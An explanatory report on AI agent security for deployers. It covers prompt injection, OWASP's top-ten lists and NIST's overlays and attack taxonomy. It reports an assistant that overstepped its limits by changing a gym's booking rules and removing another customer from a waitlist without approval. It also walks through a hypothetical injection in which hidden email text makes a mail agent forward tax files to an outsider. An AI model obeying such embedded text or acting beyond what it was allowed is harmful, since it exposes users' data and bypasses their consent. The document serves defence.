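# Community vulnerability lists, vendor frameworks and formal standards in AI agent security

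## AI agents, their security failures and the documents meant to prevent them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to sort mail, handle support tickets, write code and manage purchasing. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business, as distinct from the developer of the model or the seller of the finished agent.

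Several kinds of organisation offer security advice to deployers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes free, volunteer-written lists of risks. Companies that sell models, agents, cloud services or security products publish frameworks, alone or in coalitions. Formal bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issue guidance and standards through set procedures. All these organisations borrow freely from one another, and none has worked on agent security for long. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote, lists "the immaturity of relevant standards" among the factors that make agents riskier. It advises using agents only for low-risk,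 non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the co-authors, announced the guidance on 1 May.

### The parts of an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. The model only turns text into more text. The scaffolding, which many engineers call the harness, assembles the model's starting text from the vendor's and deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each tool. If the model's output requests a tool, such as a mailbox search for a sender's name, the harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is done.

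Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification. Most also have some form of memory, notes kept between sessions, so a false statement stored today can influence an action weeks later. They hold credentials too, the keys or tokens they use to log in to other systems. A mail server that receives a valid token will send the message, but it has no way to check whether the user or someone else prompted the agent to send it.

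In its reply to NIST's request, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, sorted all this into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness and the environment. The environment is whatever surrounds the running agent and limits what it can access, such as a sandbox, a restricted file system or a rule about which network addresses it may contact.

### Why instructions and data share one channel

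A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a result, according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, the same layers of the model process trusted instructions and less trusted outside data, with no hard boundary between them. Prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the intent of its user or operator, exploits this. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email.

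In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads people, and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents as a command. This works because databases distinguish commands from values. In David C's example of prompt injection, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. The model only predicts the next token, so it has no equivalent distinction to enforce.

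As partial remedies, developers mark outside text with delimiters, train models to prioritize the proper instructions, and run detectors over incoming material. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. The second paper also notes that people want agents to act on what they find, a difficulty that better engineering may not remove. An agent that ignored every instruction it read could not carry out a request such as "do what the client asks in her last email".

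Developers have nonetheless reduced the risk. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's latest models scored so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests were no longer informative. But a good score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps adapting. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attacks succeeded, and a later one in which an independent researcher succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells security services.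 OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This concession perhaps deserves more weight than any single score, since OpenAI was writing about its own product.

This weakness is well demonstrated, but so far there is little public record of how much harm attackers have done with it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found real phishing emails that target AI assistants as well as their human users. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three methods, together called ReLeak, for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without a click from the victim. OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications,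 but acknowledged that raw incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

### A hostile email, step by step

This example adds a few details to a hypothetical attack from OpenAI's post on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. Suppose an accounting firm has an agent that can read a mailbox, open any file on the shared drive and send mail.

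1. An outsider sends the firm an email. The visible part is a question about an invoice. A hidden part instructs any AI assistant to find the latest tax documents and forward them to an outside address.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarise the unread mail.
3. The harness fetches the messages and adds them, hidden text included, to the model's input.
4. The model follows the hidden text and outputs a request for the tax documents. The harness opens the files.
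5. The model outputs a request to send them to the outsider. The mail server checks the agent's credentials, finds them valid and sends the message.
6. The employee receives a perfectly good summary.

OpenAI built an automated attacker for testing, which planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

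A permission limit would have broken the chain at step 4 or step 5. Summarising mail requires neither access to the shared drive nor the ability to send messages. If the agent had lacked both, the worst result would have been a bad summary. Ordinary software enforces such a limit, so it holds whatever text the model produces. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would be allowed. A random correspondent has no right to open the firm's tax files, so an agent reading that correspondent's mail should have none either. However, a firm that wants its agent to answer clients has to let it send messages.

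With an approval step, the harness would have paused at step 5 and shown the employee the recipient and the attachments. An employee who had asked for a summary would probably have noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI designed its agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. This works only as long as people read what they approve, and Anthropic warns of consent fatigue in sessions with hundreds of actions, where users start clicking through out of habit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. This makes sense because the hostile email has already influenced the agent by the time it would make that decision.

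With a log, the firm would have known which documents had left and when, although logging would not have prevented the loss. The firm might also have had an earlier warning, because an attacker is likely to need several attempts and failed tool calls leave traces. A log showing only that the agent's account sent a message with attachments would look like normal business. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and in this case the input contains the hidden instruction.

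### What the deployer controls

Few deployers can retrain a model, but they can decide which tools the agent has, what permissions go with each tool, which actions need a person's approval, and what the logs record. OWASP calls mistakes in the first three excessive agency, meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, locates the problem in the tools, credentials and scopes that the agent can reach. The six agencies give the everyday example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

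Anthropic argues that these choices usually matter more than the model's own resistance. A successful injection does little damage in a tight sandbox with narrow tools, but a great deal if the agent can reach a broad file system and stored credentials. Anthropic sells models, so it has an obvious interest in directing attention to what customers control, but sources without that interest take a similar view. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and OWASP advises designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of the replies to NIST, found a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that defences inside the model are insufficient.

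The same controls also help when there is no attacker. NIST's request has a separate class of risk for uncompromised models that still cause harm. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse. The user had wanted a class but had approved neither action. A rule requiring approval for changes to other people's bookings would have caught the removal, while an injection filter would have missed it because there was no injected instruction.

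Deployers differ in how much of an agent's security they control. A firm that builds its own agent can set every permission, but one that buys a finished assistant also gets the vendor's harness and can use only the settings the vendor exposes. For that firm, the most important security decision may be the purchase.

### Four kinds of document

The advice on offer comes in forms that do different work, and the accounting firm would get something different from each.

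A **ranked list of risks** shows readers which failures to worry about first. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The firm could learn from such a list that its mail agent is exposed and roughly why, but it would still have to work out which permissions to remove.

A **catalogue of controls** is a list of safeguards from which an organisation selects. The standard example, NIST's SP 800-53, covers information systems in general and includes controls such as least privilege and audit records. Each NIST overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. The firm would get a set of safeguards and would have to translate each into settings on its own mail server.

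A **certifiable requirement** is a text that states obligations precisely enough for an outside auditor to check whether an organisation meets them and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, is the one most businesses know. ISO also publishes guidance that is not certifiable, such as ISO/IEC 27090, the 2026 standard on security threats to AI systems. The firm could show its clients a certificate, but an auditor could certify its security management without ever testing the mail agent.

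A **technical specification** defines how pieces of software must behave to work together. One such specification, MCP, lets a tool's author mark an action as destructive, for example, and a harness can use that mark to ask for approval. Deployers receive specifications as part of the products they buy, often without anyone at the firm having read them.

A document's author does not determine what kind of document it is. A vendor can publish a list, and a standards body can publish non-binding advice. The different kinds of document also draw on one another. The six agencies refer readers to OWASP's lists, NIST's publications and baseline requirements from the European standards body ETSI, and David C arranged the advice on prompt injection to match an ETSI specification. A deployer that follows its government's guidance may therefore be indirectly following a list written by volunteers.

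### Speed, depth, capture and practice

The processes behind these documents differ in three ways that matter to a deployer: speed, technical depth and capture. Speed is the time between an attack becoming public and the publication of a text that a deployer can use against it. Technical depth is how much an engineer can configure or test from the text alone. Capture occurs when one group of participants steers a rule-making process towards its own interest and away from the process's purpose. A security company's presence on a drafting committee does not prove capture, since the people who know most about attacks often work for such companies. Evidence of capture has to come from how the process changed the text.

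These documents are worth little unless they change what the organisation deploying an agent configures, buys or audits. Suppose the accounting firm adds a sentence to its security policy saying that it follows the OWASP list, but the agent can still send any file to any address. The list has not changed the firm's practice. It would do so if someone at the firm read it and then removed the agent's ability to send files, rejected a product that keeps no usable logs, or had the auditor check the agent's permissions every year.

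The influence of these documents is hard to measure because outsiders can easily count citations but mostly cannot see deployers' settings. In January 2026 NIST was asking developers and deployers how far they had adopted the existing guidelines and what stood in their way. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the agency's digest of the replies, records wide agreement that the established principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. This agreement is about what deployers should do and does not show how many of them have changed a setting.

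## How OWASP makes its top-ten lists

OWASP publishes two lists that matter to people who deploy agents. The Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM Top 10) ranks risks in any software built on a large language model, and reached its third version in August 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications (Agentic Top 10), published in December 2025, ranks risks in agents. A volunteer group within OWASP, the GenAI Security Project, produces both. It grew out of the team behind the first LLM list and took its current name in March 2025 because, according to OWASP (2025), its focus had expanded beyond that list.

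### Who can join and who decides

OWASP's *Project Governance* lets anyone join, with no skill requirement or selection process for contributors. The project names the people who wrote or reviewed each document. Most discussion takes place on the contributors' Slack. OWASP (2026) reports more than 30,000 members, but that figure counts members on LinkedIn. Hundreds of people helped with the latest LLM list.

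The project makes most decisions by what it calls lazy consensus. Someone posts a proposal, and it stands if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours. If people object, they discuss it, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to the leader of the working group concerned, then to a core management team, and finally to the project's board. Questions about strategy or legal standing need a formal vote. Every member may give an opinion, but only the votes of working-group leaders, the core team and the board count.

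The project is open to newcomers, but its leadership largely selects itself. The project's sitting board and core team elect new board members by simple majority for two-year terms, and the board can rewrite the governance rules on its own. A volunteer gains influence by doing work that the existing leaders value. But ordinary members elect OWASP's seven-member Global Board, which sets policy and budgets for the whole foundation. The project also has corporate sponsors, and several of its leaders work for security companies.

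### From a call for entries to a list of ten

A new list begins as an "initiative", OWASP's word for a working group with an approved plan. Its founders write a one- or two-page proposal that covers goals, deliverables and people, and includes a version of the plan that costs nothing. The core team aims to review the proposal within four weeks, and then the team and the board vote over 72 hours.

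For the 2024 round, which led to the previous edition of the LLM Top 10, OWASP set aside 15 May to 15 June for new candidate risks, according to its *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions*. It assigned a named lead to each promising candidate, and the leads used feedback from a Slack channel to revise their texts before a 4 October deadline. Existing entries also had leads, and the team had marked the entry on plugin design for removal.

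The four new candidates were backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage, insecure design and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Only system prompt leakage appeared under its own name in the list that OWASP released that November. The RAG candidate seems to have become "vector and embedding weaknesses", and backdoor attacks fit under data and model poisoning. Insecure design got no entry. Cutting a list to ten therefore partly involves merging risks, so a risk without its own heading can still be covered under another.

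The Agentic Top 10 took longer to prepare. Its leads, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describe the work in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Their initiative published a taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025, then guides on threat modelling and secure development. It later circulated a draft of the list and received thousands of comments. OWASP (2025) counts more than 100 contributors and over a year of work, while the leads write of hundreds.

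A board of outside experts reviewed the list before release. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name members including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier of the Alan Turing Institute, and Alejandro Saucedo of the Institute for Ethical AI. Members from industry included Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, Egor Pushkin of Oracle Cloud, Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft, Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, and Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity, along with the security expert Chris Hughes. OWASP says the European Commission also had a representative. The panel is strong, but under OWASP's rules such a board can only advise and help validate a text, and has no binding vote. Vassilev called the result "technically sound", but his praise does not make it NIST guidance.

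### The ten agentic risks

The leads' post pairs six of the ten entries with a named incident.

| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden text replaces the task that the user set | EchoLeak, a data leak through an AI assistant |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
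| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False material in memory changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
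| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated pipelines and does more damage at each stage | None |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or departs from its task | Replit |

The hostile email to the accounting firm would fall under at least three of these entries. The hidden text hijacks the agent's goal, the agent misuses its ability to send mail, and it has access to tax files it never needed. The entries often describe stages of one attack, so anyone who counts incidents by entry has to decide which stage to count.

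The evidence in Sotiropoulos and colleagues' post is uneven. They insist that none of the ten entries is theoretical, but they name no incident for ASI07 or ASI08, the two that are mainly about agents affecting one another. Six months after the release, OWASP set up an Agentic Research Council to link academic work with practice, and Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that its first topic was multi-agent security. It seems reasonable to warn deployers early about failures between agents, but a deployer with one mail agent can safely give them lower priority.

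Neither OWASP's release nor the leads' post gives a vote count or a formula for choosing and ordering the ten entries. More is known about how the LLM list was made.

### The LLM list of August 2026

OWASP (2026) dates the new LLM Top 10 to 3 August. In the Chinese-language walkthrough *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026) found that on 12 August the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

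The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the document at length.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour, now including text hidden in images, audio or video |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or credentials |
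| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Untrustworthy models, datasets or software packages from outside |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the documents a model consults |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Cheap requests that trigger very expensive computation |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Believable false output that people or programs act on |
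| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Extraction of standing instructions, tool descriptions and other text the user cannot see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index that supplies documents to a model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Software that passes the model's output to a browser, database or terminal without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, and excessive agency rose by three. Improper output handling fell to last place, although OWASP widened the category's scope. The ranks are relative, so a fall does not mean a risk has become smaller.

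Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this edition the project, led by Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros according to Cyber Security News, also collected 7,714 incident records. ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed Wilson, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The team built programs called classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

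In the final ranking, the practitioners' vote counts for about 75% and the incident data for about 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override it. They say the data's 25% weight can move an entry by a tier when the data and the vote are far apart. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to use this way.

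### What a quarter of the weight can do

Invicti and ReversingLabs give the weights without a formula, so the following arithmetic is only an illustration. Suppose each risk has a vote score *v* and an incident score *d*, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the total is

total = 0.75*v* + 0.25*d*.

A risk that trails another on the vote then needs a lead on incidents of three times the vote gap to draw level. Since no lead can exceed 1, incidents can make up for a vote gap of at most one third.

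Misinformation fits this pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. For illustration, if it scored 0.1 on the vote and 0.9 on incidents, its total would be 0.30. That would place it above an entry with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 (total 0.275) but below one with 0.5 and 0.2 (total 0.425). In the published list, it moved up only two places.

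Prompt injection's first place is harder to reproduce. With a perfect vote score and an incident score of zero, its total would be 0.75. Sensitive information disclosure came second, and OWASP reports that its vote and incident results agreed closely. If it scored 0.9 on both, its total would be 0.90, putting it first. To stay second with that incident score, it would need a vote score below 0.7. So either practitioners put prompt injection far ahead of everything else, or the incident scores were closer together than in this example, or the method is not a plain weighted sum. Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which could mean that the team made some allowance for that count. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance of vote and incidents determined every final rank. With both scores for each entry, readers could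 tell which explanation is right.

### Why the record contains so few injections

Incidents alone would have left prompt injection outside the top ten. The document, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, attributes this to what the project calls a defense effect: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, since a bank with good guards may record few robberies and still need the guards.

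However, the count would be just as low if attackers rarely attempted prompt injection. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Patel accepts that defenses lower the count, but his distinction also allows for the possibility that familiarity drives the vote. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known attack specific to language models, so practitioners might well vote for it however much damage it was doing.

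The project also interprets its two large disagreements in opposite ways. It takes the many misinformation incidents as a sign that practitioners worry too little, and the few injection incidents as a sign that defences work. Both conclusions may be right, but the counts alone do not establish either.

Remarks by two people inside the project make the defense effect less convincing as a full explanation. Wilson says that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, defenses could be keeping the count low only through controls outside the model. But Ariel Fogel, who co-led an OWASP paper on agent governance, says that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them (Poireault, 2026, *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*). Such organisations seem unlikely to be stopping most attacks.

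The way people compile incident records may matter as much as either explanation. A vulnerability database includes flaws that nobody has exploited, so Patel is too generous in describing the incident data as a record of harm. The incidents in a separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, include real breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities, research demonstrations, red-team findings, and an entry for each type of attack in some testing tools. One incident in that dataset can also have several OWASP labels. OWASP's corpus may follow stricter rules, but its compilers would have faced the same choices. If they had to give the accounting firm's loss a single label, they could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure, and the loss would not be counted under prompt injection, which caused it.

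Data on attempted attacks would best help tell the explanations apart. If defences keep the number of incidents low, deployers' logs should show many attempts and few successes, and poorly defended firms should suffer more successful injections than well-defended ones. If practitioners worry too much, attempts should be rare even against undefended systems. Injection through images, audio and video offers a partial test, because Invicti describes it as mostly undefended, so defences cannot explain a shortage of incidents there. Someone would also have to reread the records filed under other risks and count how many began with an injection. Deployers hold most of the necessary logs, and few have a reason to publish them.

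A deployer can follow the list's main recommendation, to rely on limits outside the model, without resolving this. It would be good advice for the accounting firm even if prompt injection did not belong in the top ten.

### What the lists leave out

Neither list is complete for an agent. In 2026 OWASP separated their scopes, with the LLM Top 10 treating the model as a component of an application and the Agentic Top 10 treating it as an actor with tools and memory. The accounting firm would need both lists, whose twenty entries overlap considerably. For example, excessive agency in the LLM list and privilege abuse in the agentic list describe much the same mistake in setting up a mail agent.

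A particular firm also cannot tell from a general ranking what to fix first. The 2026 document partly addresses this with a diagram, which Eric describes. The outer ring holds the ways in for an attacker, the middle ring holds weaknesses that amplify an attack, such as excessive agency, and the centre holds the final damage. Attacks move inwards, but Eric concludes that a team should plan outwards, starting from the damage it is least able to withstand. For an accounting firm that is probably the loss of client files, so it would restrict the agent's access to those files before, say, limiting the cost of runaway computation.

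Eric also found that the recommended mitigations for six of the ten risks rely mainly on three practices: minimal permissions, authorisation checks outside the model, and validation of output before use. The other four risks need different measures, such as checks on where models and data come from, spending limits, or fact-checking. A firm that only tightens its agent's permissions would still be exposed to a bad model update or a confidently wrong answer.

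Some practitioners dispute the emphasis on restriction. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues that limiting an agent's freedom also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. An agent generates its behaviour anew on every run, so nobody can approve it all in advance. Maccherone would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and learning from them. This makes sense for failures that a firm can undo, but it does little for the accounting firm, which cannot recall tax documents once an outsider has them.

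The lists have little to say about who in an organisation should be responsible for an agent, or when the organisation is not ready to run one. OWASP addressed this in June 2026 with its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which Poireault describes. A deployer first places each agent in one of six categories:

- AT0: tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge
- AT1: assistants that a vendor fully controls
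- AT2: AI platforms that use the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code
- AT3: agents that staff assemble on low-code platforms
- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: agents that the organisation builds itself

At AT0 nobody supervises the tool, while at AT5 the deployer controls the agent's identity, tools and boundaries, so a higher number does not necessarily mean more danger.

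The deployer then rates its own governance from 0 to 3. At level 0, it does not recognise that agents bring distinct risks. At level 1, it runs pilots without defined limits. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human involvement in high-impact decisions, though monitoring is only periodic. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, a way to stop agents at once, and policies that software enforces. A colour-coded grid shows which combinations are acceptable. If governance falls short, the deployer can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough.

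If an employee of the accounting firm had built the mail agent on a low-code platform, and the firm had no rules about what it may do, it would be an AT3 agent under level 1 governance at best. For a small firm, cutting the agent's permissions would be much cheaper than strengthening governance. Using the model at least requires someone to make that choice, which a ranked list does not. Poireault's report contains no evidence that organisations with better ratings have fewer incidents.

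OWASP has a separate series of guides for engineers. One of them, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* of 10 November 2026, covers architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. The project has also accepted the Agent Control Standard, a donated text about enforcing rules at runtime. Together these fill many of the gaps in the lists, but they only help people who have time to read them. Sotiropoulos acknowledged this at the launch of the maturity model: "There is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again." Between 27 October and 24 November 2026 the project published five guides, three of them parts of a single work on data security.

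## How NIST writes guidance on agent security

NIST works more slowly than OWASP, especially on texts that organisations will use as the basis for audits. In August 2025 it announced a plan to adapt its main catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents, but on 2 December 2026 the project's page still listed no draft for agents. NIST can move quickly when a text is general and voluntary. In October 2026 it and two other agencies issued ten practices for managing incidents involving agents, about five months after a workshop on the subject.

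### From concept paper to final text

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and does not regulate companies. When it requested information on agents in January 2026, it cited its legal authority to support research on measurement and best practices and to help industry improve its products. Federal agencies must apply the controls in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, to most of their systems, except mainly national security systems. Private firms can ignore NIST's guidance unless a contract or law incorporates it, as some state laws do.

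A document typically goes through five steps, though NIST can skip or repeat some of them.

1. NIST issues a concept paper that describes a problem and a possible project, and asks whether the plan is sensible.
2. It holds workshops, sometimes with an annotated outline for participants to discuss.
3. The authors write an initial public draft, and NIST sets a deadline for comments, usually some weeks away.
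4. The authors revise the text. NIST may then publish a second draft, as it did with its guidelines on the misuse of powerful models.
5. NIST publishes the final version.

Anyone can comment, and some projects have an open Slack channel, much like OWASP's. But contributors have no vote, and NIST decides what goes into the text and when it is final.

The early documents are of little use to a deployer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves to other systems, consists mostly of questions. One is how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. An engineer at the accounting firm with the mail agent would have the same question and find no answer in the paper.

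### The control overlays

Many controls in SP 800-53 are very general because they have to suit every kind of information system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that people writing an overlay can select and modify controls, add guidance on implementing them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. Many organisations already have staff and procedures for SP 800-53. They could use an overlay to extend these to AI without building a second system.

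The idea for control overlays came from a workshop whose participants wanted practical guidelines based on frameworks they already used, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The concept paper, which NIST published on 14 August 2025, proposed five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for AI developers.

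In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for the predictive case, meaning software that forecasts outcomes from past data. The two examples are predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. The outline also gives the planned order of publication:

- IR 8605: overview and method
- IR 8605A: predictive AI
- IR 8605B: generative AI
- IR 8605C: AI developers
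- IR 8605D: agents, both single and in groups

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. It expected to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

That schedule seems to have slipped. On 2 December 2026, the latest text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was still the January outline. The page listed no draft overlay for agents or predictive AI.

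The only dated news on the page since January is a name change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". On 20 October, NIST therefore renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), keeping the same five use cases. Its AI centre, CAISI, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for its guidance now has to try both terms. SI also has another meaning in SP 800-53, where it is the code for system and information integrity controls such as SI-04, which covers monitoring systems of any kind.

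### How an overlay would change one control

NIST builds an overlay by matching the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use case.

The outline includes a worked entry for AC-06, least privilege. In the catalogue, this control requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The entry for predictive AI keeps that requirement and adds that least privilege should also cover services, models and other non-human identities, including AI agents. According to the entry, organisations should consider giving each automated component its own identity and limiting its account to particular datasets and computing resources. The entry also states that AC-06 applies throughout the system's life and lists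 the attacks it helps to counter.

NIST has published no equivalent entry for agents, but the accounting firm example can illustrate one. The requirement would again stay the same. In the added explanation, NIST might advise the firm to treat each of the agent's tools as a separate kind of access and to withhold any tool that the current task does not need. An agent summarising mail would then have only read access to one mailbox. The entry would list indirect prompt injection among the relevant attacks. An assessor could test the result by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open a tax file.

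Some controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, and an overlay can suggest values for them. For RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning, the outline proposes scanning when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An agent overlay could sensibly add a scan whenever the agent gains a new tool.

The outline's summary table has eleven sample controls. NIST expands the explanation of all eleven and suggests a value for one, RA-05, but changes none of the requirements. The list is incomplete, and NIST asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls. But if the final overlays follow the same pattern, they will mainly explain how existing requirements apply to AI, and an organisation that already interprets those requirements sensibly may not have to change much.

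The outline's advice on SI-03(08), a control for detecting unauthorised commands, would cause problems if NIST carried it over to agents. It recommends examining incoming data for system commands in much the same way as programmers identify SQL injection. David C warned against this comparison. A filter may catch some hostile text, but an agent overlay would have to treat it as a partial measure.

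The other is the assumption that the organisation has already implemented NIST's "moderate" baseline, a large set of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious harm. Federal agencies and their bigger contractors may well have done so, but a small accounting firm almost certainly has not, and would lack the security programme that the overlay is meant to extend. NIST says it will revisit this assumption in light of the feedback.

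### A common vocabulary for attacks

The overlays depend on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose earlier editions were numbered AI 100-2. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December.

Hamin (2026) wrote the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with Apostol Vassilev, also of NIST, and one co-author each from Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. Vassilev was also on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's Agentic Top 10, so at least one person has influenced how both NIST and OWASP describe the risks of agents.

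The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The hostile email to the accounting firm would be an attack on a system already in use. The attacker wants confidential files, needs only to send a message that the agent will read, and can succeed without knowing how the model works. Recording the goal separately from the method would help with the labelling problem in OWASP's incident data.

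The draft has a new index of attacks on agents, so that other documents can cite a specific attack. The overlay outline already uses codes from the 2025 edition this way, linking AC-06 to two of them. It would make sense to settle the list of agent attacks before matching controls to it, though NIST has not given this as its reason for leaving agents until last. The draft also describes mitigations, but its main purpose is to provide a common language for other standards and practice guides. Deployers will probably encounter it mostly through those documents.

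### The Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, led the third line of work. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI.

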